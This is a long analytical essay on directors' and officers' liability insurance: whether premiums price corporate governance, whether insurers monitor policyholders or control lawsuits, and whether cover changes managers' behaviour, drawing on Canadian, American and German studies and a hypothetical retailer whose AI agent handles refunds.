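*The Directors' and Officers' Insurance Premium* (Core, 2000) studied 110 companies from an initial sample of 246 whose financial years ended between June 1993 and May 1994. Of the companies excluded, 84 had no insurance, and the others relied on a parent company's policy or published incomplete figures. The median premium was about C$103,000 a year, and the median coverage limit was C$20 million.

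Core calls governance strong when outside shareholders can tightly control managers, and measures it in nine ways. Three describe ownership: the share of votes that inside directors control, the share of the company's value that they own, and whether any outsider owns at least 10 percent. Votes and value can differ widely because about a third of the companies had more than one class of shares. Three describe the board: the proportion of directors who are outsiders, the proportion of those outsiders who joined after the chief executive, and whether the chief executive also chairs the board. The other three are executives' employment contracts, golden parachutes (payments to executives who lose their jobs in a takeover) and defences against takeovers.

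Core then compared companies with similar business risk, judged by their size, profitability, lawsuits, American business and the chief executive's years on the board. Five of the nine measures had a statistically significant link to the premium, though two only narrowly. Core also combined all nine into a single score. A company one standard deviation below average on that score, which usually means worse than about five-sixths of the sample, paid roughly 32 percent more. The other rows in this table convert Core's estimates in the same way.

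| Difference between otherwise similar companies | Extra premium |
|---|---|
| Governance one standard deviation weaker | 32% |
| Listed on an American exchange | 36% |
| Twice the assets | 34% |
| Sales or assets in the United States | 33% |
| Past or pending lawsuits | 26% |

Weak governance therefore affected premiums about as much as an American listing did. But part of the 32 percent difference arose because weakly governed companies bought higher coverage limits. For the same limit, Core's estimates imply a difference of about 23 percent.

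Even that is probably too high, because Core weighted each governance measure by the strength of its link to these same 110 premiums. With nine measures and so few companies, some of those links will be due to chance, which inflates the governance score's apparent link to premiums.

The basic finding is more reliable than the exact figure. It held when Core controlled for industry, share price volatility and the size of the retention. Core also found that chief executives earned about 26 percent more at companies whose governance scores were one standard deviation weaker. This suggests that the score reflects loose control of managers, and not only some unrelated trait that attracts lawsuits.

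### How underwriters turn governance into a price

Baker and Griffith asked insurers what they considered when setting premiums, which Core's results don't show. Between late 2004 and early 2006, they interviewed 21 underwriters from 14 insurers, as well as six brokers, four corporate risk managers, four claims handlers, three actuaries and three lawyers.

An underwriter reads the company's application, does some independent research and then meets senior managers, often including the chief financial officer. The underwriter usually signs a confidentiality agreement first, so managers can discuss things that investors don't know. The underwriter uses a formula to set a starting price. Every insurer's formula used the company's market value, most used its industry, and many used the volatility of its share price.

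The underwriter then adjusts this price for things that are harder to measure, which people in the trade often called culture and character. Baker and Griffith take culture to mean the incentives and constraints inside a company, including the unwritten ones. Underwriters want to know how executives earn their bonuses, whether internal controls work and how bad news reaches senior managers. One underwriter mentioned a suit accusing the motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson of sending dealers more motorcycles than they could sell, and guessed that the cause was a sales executive chasing a monthly bonus, too far down the company for the board to notice. The retailer's refund agent could distort profits similarly.

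Underwriters use "character" mostly to mean arrogance and appetite for risk. One underwriter asked a manufacturer's chief financial officer whether the company had ever polluted an aquifer, and he replied, "It was a small aquifer." The underwriter concluded that he argued with rules instead of fixing problems. An actuary thought the best questions for a chief executive might be about speeding tickets, drinking and extramarital affairs.

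Formal features of the kind Core measured seemed to matter less. Underwriters considered board independence, but they discussed takeover defences only when the interviewers raised the subject. Core's measures may still predict premiums if companies with weak boards also tend to have the cultures that worry underwriters.

Underwriters adjust the starting price with credits, which lower it, and debits, which raise it. One insurer with an unusually quantitative method would charge a company 10 to 20 percent more for a very poor score from a governance rating firm. A broker estimated that underwriters could raise or lower the price by up to 40 percent on their own judgment.

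It is hard to know how consistently underwriters use this discretion. The actuaries doubted that underwriters applied the same factors in the same way over time, and one former underwriter recalled colleagues who "threw a number out of the hat". A broker said one insurer gave very good deals at the end of a month if it was behind on its sales target. Underwriters also have an interest in saying their judgment matters, since an insurer that priced by formula alone would need fewer of them.

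The interviews may also reflect their timing, because insurers had become much stricter after scandals such as Enron and prices were only beginning to soften. One broker said that attention to governance was already fading. Still, the underwriters described trying to charge for bad governance, and Core found higher prices for it in another country a decade earlier, so badly governed companies probably do pay more, at least some of the time.

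### When every premium moves together

Verstein takes a much bleaker view and writes that premium increases are "almost lockstep". His only cited support is a sentence from a 2007 article by Alicia Davis Evans, which says competition appears to prevent premiums from fully reflecting governance risk. That is a weaker claim, because premiums could still reflect some of that risk.

Premiums swing widely across the whole market. According to Grzadkowska, in *D&O insurance can't stay this cheap as assumed risks outpace premiums*, the reinsurer TransRe calculated in 2018 that American prices had fallen 15 percent since 2013, even though claims were taking a growing share of premiums. The data company S&P Global reports that the industry's total premiums then rose 19.7 percent in 2019 and 40.9 percent in 2020, although those totals also depend on how much cover companies bought. More recently, the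 broker Woodruff Sawyer, in *D&O Looking Ahead to 2026*, reported lower costs in every group of public companies it tracks, whether sorted by size, industry or years since listing. Competition was still keeping premiums flat or slightly lower for many buyers in April 2026, according to PropertyCasualty360's *D&O Insurance Market Conditions in 2026*.

None of this contradicts Core, because premiums can rise for every company while badly governed ones still pay more. Suppose a well-governed company pays $800,000 and a similar but badly governed one pays 32 percent more, or $1.056 million. If premiums rise by 40 percent across the market, the two companies will pay $1.12 million and $1.48 million, and the badly governed one will still pay 32 percent more.

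Now suppose the second company fixes its governance just before the rise and its insurer rewards it in full. The company will pay $1.12 million, $64,000 more than the year before. Its managers have saved about $360,000, but they will see this only if someone tells them what the company would otherwise have paid.

Competition has mixed effects on the gap. It should lower the price for a well-governed company that pays too much, because rivals will want it as a customer. But the insurer that wins a badly governed company may simply be the one that noticed the fewest problems. If four insurers ask the retailer who checks its refunds and charge extra because nobody does, a fifth that never asks can offer the ordinary price and win. Baker and Griffith found that underwriters usually know roughly what their rivals will charge and adjust their own prices accordingly.

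### Whether the extra cost is large enough

For a company paying Core's median premium, an extra 32 percent comes to about C$33,000 a year. That is small for the median company in the sample, which had assets of roughly C$800 million. It is also small compared with the additional pay that chief executives received under weaker governance, which was about C$170,000 a year at the median, based on Core's figures. A chief executive who benefits from a compliant board is unlikely to give it up to save the company a fifth of that amount on insurance.

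American premiums can be much higher, so the retailer is a better test. Better checks on refunds would cost it $500,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $40 million settlement from 4 percent to 2 percent. The checks would save it an average of $100,000 a year in retentions, so they would be worthwhile only if the annual premium fell by at least $400,000.

If the premium equals the insurers' expected payments of $1.4 million, a 20 percent discount is worth only $280,000. The retailer would lose $120,000 a year by running the checks, even though its insurers would save $700,000. The same discount would cover the cost of the checks if the retailer paid a premium of $2 million or more, perhaps because it also faced other risks. But underwriters give that discount for the quality of a whole board, so a single control is unlikely to earn it.

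Baker and Griffith suspected in 2007 that the differences in premiums might be too small, although they thought premiums were large enough to influence some companies. One of their reasons was that cases tend to settle within the policy limit, because investors' lawyers would rather take an insurer's money than pursue managers for their savings. Suppose two companies each have $35 million of insurance, and misconduct costs investors $50 million at one and $500 million at the other. If both cases settle for about $35 million, the insurers lose about the same amount on each and have little reason to charge more for the larger harm.

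In a later presentation, Griffith accepted that insurers try to match price to risk but asked whether this deters misconduct. Baker and Griffith concluded in their 2010 book, *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct*, that premiums do not vary enough to do so. This is compatible with their earlier finding that underwriters care about governance, because the book's conclusion is about the size of the differences in premiums.

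### What happens when a company improves

Core's comparison of different companies at one time cannot show whether a company that improves its governance gets a lower premium. *Information Embedded in Directors and Officers Insurance Purchases* (Gupta and Prakash, 2012) provides the best evidence on that. It covers 93 Canadian companies in at least two of the years 1998, 2000 and 2002, and compares each company with itself over time. This removes the effect of anything about a company that stays the same, such as a cautious founder or a permanently risky industry.

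| Governance feature | Premium compared with similar companies, in Core | Premium when the same company changes, in Gupta and Prakash |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders own more of the company's value | Lower | Lower |
| Insiders control more votes | Higher | No clear change |
| More outside directors | Lower | No clear change |
| More outside directors who joined under the current chief executive | Higher | No clear change |
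| Employment contracts for executives | Higher | No clear change |
| A large outside shareholder | No clear difference | Lower |
| Takeover defences | No clear difference | No clear change, but companies buy more cover |

Only one of Core's five significant measures, insiders' share of the company's value, also predicts how the premium changes when a company changes, so a company that adds outside directors may not get a discount.

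Gupta and Prakash's estimates imply that the price of unchanged cover fell by only about 7 percent when a company gained a large outside shareholder. Premiums fell by about 17 percent, but these companies also reduced their limits by about 16 percent. By comparison, the median price per dollar of cover in the sample rose by about 23 percent between 2000 and 2002.

Insurers may still reward improvements despite these results. Boards change slowly, so a study of 93 companies over four years could easily miss a modest discount. The result for large shareholders is also uncertain, because they may invest in companies that are already becoming safer.

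Gupta and Prakash also found that companies bought lower limits and performed better when insiders had more voting power than their shareholdings would predict. They think this shows that the amount of insurance contains information about managers that formal measures of governance miss. Gillan and Panasian (2015), in *On Lawsuits, Corporate Governance, and Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance*, similarly found that Canadian companies with more cover were more likely to face lawsuits. But a company chooses its own limit, so neither result shows that insurers charge better-managed companies less.

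Insurers have good reasons to reward improvement slowly. A new policy also covers suits over older conduct, so a retailer that starts checking refunds today still exposes its insurer to suits over the two years when nobody checked them. Culture and character are also hard to change, and it is even harder to prove the change to an underwriter who meets the managers once a year. An underwriter may accurately charge a company more because its chief executive is arrogant, without giving the executive any practical way to reduce the premium.

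A past lawsuit affects the premium more clearly, raising it by about 18 percent in Gupta and Prakash's study, although companies did not buy more cover after being sued. If the insurer raised the premium only to recover its money, as a passive insurer does, better governance would do little to lower it.

Companies may not press for a discount either. *Three Insights From the Canadian D&O Insurance Market* (Boyer, 2007) found that the best predictor of whether a company buys this insurance is whether it bought it the year before, which suggests that managers seldom reconsider the decision. In the United States, 93 to 96 percent of customers stayed with their insurer each year from 2013 to 2018, according to figures Verstein collected from the broker Aon.

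### The missing American prices

Shareholder litigation has far higher stakes in the United States, but companies there don't have to publish their premiums. Insurers do file pricing plans with state regulators, and Baker and Griffith examined some of them. The plans gave underwriters so much freedom that the filings were little use for predicting premiums. A senior underwriter at one insurer also said its real formula was "very different" from the filed one, which the insurer used only to check that it was complying with the rules.

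When Baker and Griffith wrote, the main American survey of premiums relied on voluntary responses from companies. Researchers had tried combining it with public information about companies, and one had obtained private data. But even a complete list of prices would not include an underwriter's opinion of a company's culture. Recent legal scholarship, including articles by Verstein and Miazad, has not filled this gap.

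Canadian results may not hold for American premiums. In the early 1990s, Canadian investors were less likely than American investors to bring weak suits just because a share price had fallen. If American companies face such suits however well they are run, governance should explain less of their premiums. But American suits cost more, which gives an insurer a stronger reason to investigate how a company is run.

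To find out whether a company that improves its governance gets lower premiums, researchers would need the quotes that individual American companies received before and after a specific change, along with quotes for similar companies that changed nothing. The comparison group would separate the effect of the change from the market's general rise or fall. Brokers collect such quotes every year, but in private negotiations.

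## Do insurers watch companies or control lawsuits after selling a policy?

An insurer may question a company closely before selling it a policy and then rarely check on it until a claim arrives. Verstein calls the early checks "vetting" and any later ones, whether during the year or at renewal, "monitoring". AI agents make monitoring more important. The retailer could raise its agent's refund limit or switch to a new model a week after buying its policy, and an insurer that had only vetted it wouldn't find out.

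### Help that companies did not want

The main evidence on monitoring comes from the same research project as the interviews on pricing. In their "Missing Monitor" article, Baker and Griffith reported that insurers neither monitored how companies were run during the policy nor managed their defense costs once someone sued. Underwriters, brokers and others in the trade told them that insurers sometimes advised companies on preventing losses. But companies did not have to follow the advice to renew their policies, and insurers did not systematically require precautions before selling a policy.

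Baker and Swedloff (2013) report in *Regulation by Liability Insurance* that directors and officers insurers gave companies little substantive advice. Insurers sent out newsletters and brochures, which both underwriters and brokers regarded as marketing. Some helped to train directors or supported organisations that promote good governance. They gave no discounts for specific precautions. They seldom lobbied the SEC or tried to change Delaware law, whereas car insurers have pressed governments for airbags and seatbelts. Only one directors and officers insurer had seriously researched how to prevent losses, and it later went out of business.

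A senior figure in the industry told Baker and Griffith that, in the early days of a new insurer, he and a colleague wrote detailed recommendations for a customer and mailed them. He said the customer sent them back and didn't want them in its files.

These accounts are credible partly because they are unflattering. The same underwriters were keen to say their judgment mattered in setting prices, so they had good reason to mention monitoring if they did any. The evidence is dated, however, because the interviews ended in early 2006.

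Baker and Griffith favor an explanation based on the agency problem, in which executives choose insurance that leaves them free to run the company as they like. Shareholders can't easily object, because courts defer to managers on ordinary business decisions such as buying insurance.

A column in Insurance Journal, written soon after the article appeared, gave other reasons. Like the commentator Kevin LaCroix, the columnist blamed competition, arguing that an insurer can't use a discount to persuade buyers to accept advice when ten rivals will give them the same discount without conditions. The column added that good advisers are expensive, and that insurance executives who made their careers in other kinds of cover may not see why they should pay for them. It also doubted that the advice would work, because a company "can do everything right and still get sued". Miazad similarly reports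 from the original interviews that the few insurers that had invested in prevention gave up because they couldn't show that it reduced claims.

The columnist rejected the idea that insurance encourages misconduct, arguing that most managers fear regulators and being known for fraud. But managers with those fears should welcome help, and the columnist admitted that many did not.

Good evidence that a particular check on AI agents prevents losses might change companies' minds if they refused help because nobody could show that it worked, but it wouldn't help much if managers refused because they wanted to be left alone. The brown envelope story suggests that even a conscientious manager might refuse, because investors' lawyers can use written recommendations that a company received and didn't follow. A retailer might refuse a report on its refund agent for that reason alone, even if it intended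 to fix some of the problems.

The columnist suggested that brokers could give the advice instead, since companies already treat them as consultants. But the main reason to trust an insurer's advice over anyone else's is that the insurer pays the claim if the advice is bad, and a broker doesn't.

### Who runs the defence

Under most car and home insurance, the insurer hires the defence lawyer and decides whether to settle. It is spending its own money, so it has a reason to keep the bill down and to fight weak claims. Under directors and officers policies, by contrast, the company and its managers choose their lawyers and direct the defence, and the insurer reimburses them. Baker and Swedloff note that large companies often control their own defence under other commercial policies too.

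The insurer can refuse to pay unreasonable defence costs or to consent to an unreasonable settlement, but both protections are weaker than they look. It is hard to prove that a law firm's bill is unreasonable when the defendants face a claim for hundreds of millions of dollars. Baker and Swedloff report that policyholders regularly settle without the insurer's consent and then sue the insurer for withholding it unreasonably.

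Legal bills reduce the insurance money left for a settlement, which should give managers some reason to watch the bills, but only if the settlement might exceed what is left. If the retailer expects to settle for $10 million and has $35 million of insurance, another $5 million of legal work costs its managers nothing.

An insurer that stays out of the defence also learns less. Baker and Swedloff point out that insurers learn what causes losses by handling claims, and can use this knowledge when they set prices or give advice. An insurer that ran the retailer's defence would see the agent's logs and the emails of the people who were supposed to read them. One that only reviews invoices and settlement proposals may learn what the suit cost but not how to prevent another.

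### How the limit shapes a settlement

For *How the Merits Matter* (2009), Baker and Griffith turned from underwriting to lawsuits, interviewing lawyers for both sides, claims managers, brokers, mediators, expert witnesses and the "monitoring counsel" whom insurers hire to follow a case that someone else is defending. They found that investors and managers together press the insurer to settle, on terms that may not reflect the claim's strength.

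Insurers are under pressure to settle because, as described earlier, an insurer that refuses a reasonable offer within the policy limit may have to pay a later judgment in full. Suppose the retailer's investors claim $200 million and have a 10 percent chance of winning all of it at trial. The retailer has already spent its retention, $35 million of insurance remains, and we ignore further legal bills.

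| Chance that investors win $200 million | Insurers' average loss from a trial if the limit caps it | Insurers' average loss if they must pay the whole judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.5 million | $20 million |
| 20% | $7 million | $40 million |

If the insurers never had to pay more than the policy limit, they would reject any settlement offer above $3.5 million. The risk of paying the whole judgment gives them a reason to settle for up to $20 million.

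That is not obviously a bad result, because the claim is worth $20 million on average. But nobody knows whether the chance is 10 percent, and if the insurers fear it could be 20 percent, they may pay the full $35 million. The managers will encourage them to, since a settlement within the limit costs the managers nothing, while a trial could end in a judgment that exceeds their insurance or a finding of fraud that cancels it.

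Trials rarely show what such claims are worth because, as Klausner and colleagues note, nearly all the suits that courts do not dismiss end in settlement. As Griffith describes, lawyers therefore value a case by looking at other settlements, which are opaque and were reached under the same pressures.

The tower can further weaken insurers' resistance. Defence costs come out of the primary policy first. If the legal fees for a trial would use up the primary policy's $15 million, the primary insurer pays the same amount whether the retailer wins, loses or settles, so it has no financial reason to fight a weak suit. The excess insurer has a financial reason to fight, but it usually has even less contact with the defence.

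Insurers still have some leverage. Besides invoking the fraud exclusion, they can threaten to cancel the policy over a lie in the application, then drop the threat if the company contributes to the settlement. Griffith calls this "cashing in" a coverage defence. He thinks the threat to cancel is weak, because an insurer known for cancelling policies would struggle to sell them. The company normally pays the contribution, rather than the managers responsible.

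Baker and Swedloff observe that policy limits are much lower than the damages investors could win for an egregious fraud, so a company that commits one may have to pay a large part of the cost itself. This may preserve some deterrence against scandals that threaten a company's survival, but it does much less to deter smaller failures, such as two quarters of bad refunds.

### Why high renewal rates are hard to interpret

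An insurer that can't direct the defence could still refuse to renew the policy. But Aon's figures suggest that companies have little reason to expect this, since 93 to 96 percent of customers stayed with the same insurer each year from 2013 to 2018. If departures each year were random, about 72 percent of companies would have kept the same insurer through all six years.

Even the few departures overstate how often insurers refuse, because some of those companies must have left for a better offer. Verstein cites Roberta Romano's 1989 account of insurers dropping customers when liability suddenly increased, but finds no sign that insurers still do this. Those insurers were also reacting to a market-wide change, which gives an individual company little reason to improve.

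High renewal doesn't prove that insurers ignore governance, though. Several things could produce the same figures:

- Insurers may turn away the worst companies at the start, leaving customers worth keeping.
- They may respond to a decline in governance by raising the price or retention, or by offering a lower limit, and still renew.
- Companies may behave well because they fear refusal, in which case insurers would rarely need to refuse.

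The last possibility, that the threat of refusal changes behaviour, is the hardest to reconcile with the interviews. The threat can work only if the company knows what would trigger a refusal, and Baker and Griffith found that insurers set no such conditions. If the insurer has never mentioned refunds, for example, the retailer won't know that checking them could prevent a refusal.

The simplest way for an insurer to find out what has changed is to ask, but insurers don't always do so. When a company first buys cover or raises its limit, an insurer can ask whether anyone there knows of facts that might lead to a claim, and the policy then won't cover claims arising from anything the company discloses. Verstein quotes LaCroix as saying in 2010 that insurers ask this only "sometimes" when they renew a policy. One good reason to leave it out is that a company that has paid for continuous cover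 would reasonably object to losing it for a problem that arose while it was insured. But if the insurer doesn't ask, the retailer may never have to tell it that someone has noticed strange refunds.

Aon's percentages don't show which customers left, who ended the relationship or how the terms changed for those that stayed, so researchers can't tell from them whether refusal disciplines companies.

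### Climate change as a counterexample

Miazad's study of climate risk is the strongest evidence that these insurers can take more interest in how boards work. Between November 2021 and February 2023, Miazad interviewed and held roundtable discussions with people in and around the industry, including six brokers, at least thirteen underwriters, and a mix of lawyers, corporate risk managers, investors and campaigners. Some participants were leading their companies' work on climate, and participants suggested other people to include, so the group was likely to be more enthusiastic than the average underwriter. Miazad does not present them as typical.

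Underwriters said that environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues, which had once been almost ignored, now came up at nearly every customer meeting. If a company had promised to reach net zero emissions by 2030, one underwriter wanted to see a plan and then ask each year whether the company was on target. Another asked how the board learned about the risks most critical to the business, whether a special committee oversaw them, and whether any director had relevant expertise. Some insurers bought climate data or were building their own tools to predict losses.

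Asking about progress every year counts as monitoring in Verstein's sense, and it goes further than anything Baker and Griffith heard about. But it is still a conversation at renewal, and it relies largely on what the company chooses to say. Miazad writes that insurers use the answers to decide prices, terms and whether to offer cover. One underwriter said better risks get better prices, but Miazad concedes that how this works is unclear. The study did not measure whether any company changed its behaviour or faced fewer suits.

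The most organised effort was a scheme that the broker Marsh announced in 2021. A company pays a law firm to assess how it handles ESG issues, and if the result is good, Marsh uses a summary to seek better terms from participating insurers. Four insurers joined at first, and later six. The scheme spares insurers the cost of the assessment, but they never see it in full, and a company with a bad result can keep it to itself. Underwriters said they valued the scheme mainly as a sign that a company was making an effort.

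Something similar would be easy to set up for AI agents. The retailer could hire a specialist to test whether its staff catch bad refunds and send the insurer a favourable summary. But the insurer would learn little from the summary unless it also saw the failures, or at least knew how many tests the retailer had commissioned.

### Why climate losses change the insurer's incentives

Miazad accepts that an insurer facing more shareholder suits can usually charge more, but argues that climate change is different because it threatens the insurer's whole business. A company that ignores climate change may cause a claim on its directors and officers policy, while the resulting storms and fires cause claims on property and life insurance. Insurers also invest their premiums, and American insurers had about $536 billion in fossil fuel-related activities in 2019. An insurer can't make up for losses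 on its other policies and its investments by raising the premium on one policy.

Companies also had more reason than usual to cooperate. They were already collecting climate information for investors, so giving it to an insurer took little extra work. Several underwriters said customers valued hearing what had led to claims elsewhere.

The argument about incentives has a gap, because an insurer that spends money persuading one board to cut emissions receives very little of the benefit. One customer's emissions hardly affect the number of storms, and every insurer in the world shares any benefit from reducing them. Acting together could help, but Miazad reports that fear of competition law stops insurers from sharing even good practice. Miazad also acknowledges that most insurers did not yet consider climate risk in their own investments.

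The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance once had thirty members with about 15 percent of the world's insurance premiums. Several large insurers left after Republican politicians in the United States accused such alliances of breaking competition law. The alliance disbanded in April 2024, and a looser forum replaced it. The alliance never worked on directors and officers insurance, so its collapse doesn't show that underwriters stopped asking boards about climate, and nobody seems to have since checked whether they did.

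More recent evidence is thin. Verstein's 2022 statement that insurers devote "essentially zero effort" to monitoring existing customers rests mainly on Baker and Griffith's interviews, so it is not a new observation. In Lowenstein Sandler's *New Year, New D&O Insurance Trends* (2026), a law firm podcast, Matthew Kerman was asked what concerns insurers at renewal, and he began with strong balance sheets and cybersecurity before turning to companies that had started holding digital assets. Insurers' questions have evidently changed since 2006, and insurers can quickly start asking about a new risk. But questions at renewal don't show that anyone checks the answers or looks at the company again before the next renewal. Falling prices also make monitoring harder, because a company with plenty of other offers can refuse an intrusive insurer.

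### Whether AI creates the same incentive

AI could meet Miazad's condition in one respect. If thousands of companies build their agents on the same model, a single flaw could cause losses at many of them in the same month. One insurer might then have to cover shareholder suits under some policies and customer claims or data theft under others. Its investments could also fall if the affected companies lost value.

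The comparison with climate is imperfect, partly because an insurer that pays for the retailer to improve its refund checks has a better chance of getting its money back. Most of the benefit stays with the retailer and its own insurers.

Suppose a yearly inspection of the agent would cost $400,000 and cut the chance of the $40 million settlement from 4 percent to 2 percent. The primary insurer would pay $15 million of that settlement, so the inspection would save it an average of $300,000 a year and wouldn't be worth buying. Now suppose the same insurer has also sold the retailer another policy, and pays an average of $300,000 a year under it for the agent's mistakes. If the inspection halves those losses as well, the total saving is $450,000 a year and the insurer should pay for it.

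This works only if the people who sell the two policies talk to each other. One underwriter Miazad quotes recalled an industry of "pure silos", in which nobody spoke to colleagues selling other kinds of cover. In 2022, AIG began testing a system for sharing ESG information among its underwriters, and an insurer could share reports on AI agents the same way. It would also need to combine the savings from both policies, because an underwriter whose bonus depends on directors and officers policies has little reason to pay for an inspection that mostly helps the cyber insurance team.

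The retailer can limit the damage that a flaw in a shared model does to its own business, but only the developer can fix the flaw. An insurer worried about thousands of simultaneous claims may get more protection from finding out which model each customer uses and limiting how many use the same one. It could also exclude AI losses altogether. Either would protect the insurer without anyone reading the retailer's logs, so the prospect of large, connected losses doesn't by itself give insurers a reason to improve how companies supervise their agents.

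## Do insured managers behave differently?

Insurers seem to charge badly governed companies only a little more, and they rarely check on a company during the policy. If so, managers with more cover should take more risks. But finding more accounting scandals at heavily insured companies would not prove this, because managers who expect trouble have good reason to buy more insurance, a problem researchers call self-selection.

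The retailer's finance chief might double the company's cover from $35 million to $70 million and then stop worrying about the refund agent. Or the finance chief might buy the extra cover because they were already worried about the agent. In both cases, an outsider would see a higher limit followed by a lawsuit.

Shareholders can also want managers to be insured. In *Heterogeneous Beliefs and the Demand for D&O Insurance by Listed Companies*, Egger, Radulescu and Rees (2014) model shareholders who plan to sell soon and want managers to pursue projects that briefly lift the share price. The new owners may later sue the managers. The old owners will have sold their shares by then, so their promise to compensate the managers would be worthless, but a policy bought in advance would still pay. Egger and colleagues find that companies have more cover when they have new shareholders and markets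 are volatile. Volatility could therefore lead companies to buy more insurance, as well as result from it.

Researchers also disagree about whether self-serving managers buy more insurance. Boyer (2003), in *Is the Demand for Corporate Insurance a Habit?*, found no reason to link purchases to managers' opportunism, contradicting earlier work by Core and others.

### Loans, share prices and corrected accounts

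*Directors' and officers' liability insurance and loan spreads*, by Lin, Officer and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to deal with self-selection. It studies 615 loans to 186 large Canadian companies between 1996 and 2008. A loan's spread is the interest a bank charges above a benchmark rate, and it rises with the risk that the borrower won't repay. The paper measures cover as a company's Side A limit divided by the market value of its shares. It also looks at swings in share prices and at restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published.

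| Outcome | Gap between high and low cover | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Loan spread | 0.88 percentage points | 0.37 percentage points |
| Variance of daily share returns | 16% | 10% |
| Chance of a restatement in a given year | 6.6 percentage points | 2.0 percentage points |

The loan figures compare heavily insured companies with uninsured ones, and the adjustment accounts for size, debt, profits and similar traits. The other rows compare the more insured half of companies with the less insured half. The adjusted figures in those rows apply Lin and colleagues' estimates of what happened when the same company's cover changed. Adjustment removes more than half of the gap in loan spreads and about two-thirds of the gap in restatements, so much of the raw difference probably reflects which companies buy more cover.

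Because the measure of cover is a share of the company's market value, it doubles when the share price halves, even if the company has bought no more insurance. A company whose share price has halved is also likely to have volatile shares and expensive loans. Lin and colleagues therefore ran another test that counted only changes in the dollar limit. The effect on loan spreads hardly changed, although this test had only 166 observations. The effect on share price variance fell by nearly half, and the link with restatements became statistically weaker.

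Ontario provided another test at the end of 2005, when it made companies more exposed to suits over misleading statements in their regular disclosures. Before the change, extra cover worth 10 percent of a company's market value added about 0.13 percentage points to its loan spread, compared with about 0.6 points afterwards. Lenders might well react this way if they thought insurance was now shielding managers from a bigger threat. But the later period covered only three years, including the 2008 financial crisis, and the estimate is imprecise.

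The results also held when Lin and colleagues predicted each company's cover from the typical cover in its industry, to reduce the effect of the company's own choice. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a bad year for a whole industry could raise both cover and risk.

The effect on loans was much smaller at companies that somebody was already watching. The same extra cover added about 0.37 points to the spread at companies without a large shareholder, but only 0.08 at companies with one. It added nothing if the main bank had lent to the company in the previous five years. This suggests that banks worried about what insured managers might do unobserved. Because the loan results reflect lenders' fears, they are less direct evidence of what managers did than the results on share prices and restatements.

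Other Canadian studies have similar findings. According to a research summary by HKUST (2018), a Hong Kong university, Chen, Li and Zou found that shareholders also demand a higher return from companies with more cover. They attribute this to worse financial reporting and to risk-taking that doesn't necessarily benefit the company. In *Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance, Corporate Risk and Risk Taking*, Boyer and Tennyson (2015) studied Canadian companies from 1996 to 2005 and allowed for the fact that companies choose whether to insure. They conclude that insurers take a company's risk into account, but that cover still leads to more risk-taking. The incentive formula gives the same result when only part of the premium depends on a company's behaviour.

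These studies support one another less than the same number of independent studies would. Researchers repeatedly study Canadian companies, whose insurance cover is public, and often use the same years. A quirk of that market could affect all of their results.

### Unusually high cover in the United States

In *Directors’ and Officers’ Insurance and Opportunism in Accounting Choice*, Kim used private data on American companies to estimate how much cover a company would normally buy, given its governance and its risk of being sued. Companies with more cover than estimated were more likely to restate their earnings.

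Kim argues that plans to manipulate the accounts were not why managers bought the cover, because more than 60 percent of limits did not change from one year to the next. That makes last-minute buying unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a chief executive who is always aggressive with the accounts and always insists on generous cover. The sample was also small, since only 93 of the 8,721 insurance observations remained after Kim matched them with restatements.

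A restatement is an ambiguous sign of bad conduct because, as Kim acknowledges, well-insured managers may be more willing to admit a past mistake. If the retailer's managers discovered two quarters of bad refunds, good insurance might make them quicker to correct the accounts.

*Protecting Directors and Officers from Liability Arising from Aggressive Earnings Management* uses a different measure of aggressive accounting, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgment and not on cash received, and reports that it had no real effect on companies' demand for cover. This is some evidence against self-selection, in which companies with aggressive accounts seek more insurance. But if cover made accounting much more aggressive, the two should still tend to appear together, so the result also casts some doubt on Kim's explanation.

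### When Germany made executives pay part of the loss

In June 2009, after the financial crisis, Germany's parliament required companies that insured their management boards to leave at least 10 percent of any loss to the executive responsible for it. A policy could cap the amount an executive paid in a year, but the cap had to be at least one and a half times annual fixed pay. The rule applied to new policies from August 2009 and to existing ones by mid-2010.

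Suppose an executive earns €600,000 in fixed pay and the policy has the lowest deductible the law allows. The executive would pay €500,000 of a €5 million loss. For a €40 million loss, 10 percent would be €4 million, but the cap would limit the payment to €900,000. The person who made the decision pays this deductible, unlike an ordinary retention, which the company pays.

Germany's corporate governance code had recommended a personal deductible since 2002, but most companies ignored the advice or chose a token amount. The 2009 law therefore forced a change that companies had not wanted, which makes it the closest thing this field has to an experiment.

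In the working paper *Is Skin in the Game a Game Changer?*, Lin, Officer and colleagues compared German companies that had insurance just before the law with similar-sized companies that the law did not affect. The unaffected companies were either uninsured German companies or Austrian companies. The study excluded financial companies and covered the four years before and after 2009.

| Outcome | Change at insured German companies, relative to the others |
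|---|---|
| Share price in the five days around the first announcement | 3.4 percentage points higher |
| Market value relative to the book value of assets | About 13% higher |
| Return that shareholders demand | About 12% lower, for example 10.6% instead of 12% |
| Volatility of the share price | Lower by about a fifth of the average |
| Yearly cash flow | Higher by about 2.8% of assets, but not in every version of the test |

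The share price result is the most persuasive, because politicians first mentioned the deductible on a particular day, 23 April 2009, and the two groups' returns did not differ just before or after the five-day window. The difference in market value became clear only in the second year after the law.

In the published article, which has the same title, Lin, Officer and colleagues (2019) report that the affected companies took fewer risks in their operations and financial reporting and made better takeovers. These outcomes reflect managers' decisions more directly than a share price does. The 13 percent rise in market value does not appear in the published abstract, so it deserves less weight than the share price reaction.

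The comparison is weaker evidence than a true experiment would be. About 77 percent of German listed companies had insurance in 2008, so those without it were an unusual minority, and Austrian companies went through the recession in a different economy. Lin and colleagues got similar results when they used each comparison group separately. The same law made executives wait four years instead of two before exercising their stock options, which could itself have encouraged longer-term thinking. But the rise in market value was about the same when Lin and colleagues left out companies that paid executives in shares or options.

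Executives could also buy their own insurance for the deductible. The broker Howden's page *D&O insurance for individuals* advertises a personal policy that covers it. Commercial Risk Online's *Standalone D&O best option for German board members* describes several versions, from a cheap add-on to the company's policy to a separate private policy. The adviser it quotes considers the add-on unlawful. Lin and colleagues reply that an executive who causes a loss would still face a higher premium or worse terms. That penalty is much weaker than losing more than a year's salary, and a 13 percent gain in company value looks large for it to produce.

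The data behind these estimates do not show who bought private policies. If many executives did, making them actually pay could have a larger effect than estimated, but it would also be more likely that something else caused part of the change. The results still suggest that a policy's design can affect how managers behave, even when the amount of cover stays the same.

### Evidence that cover can help

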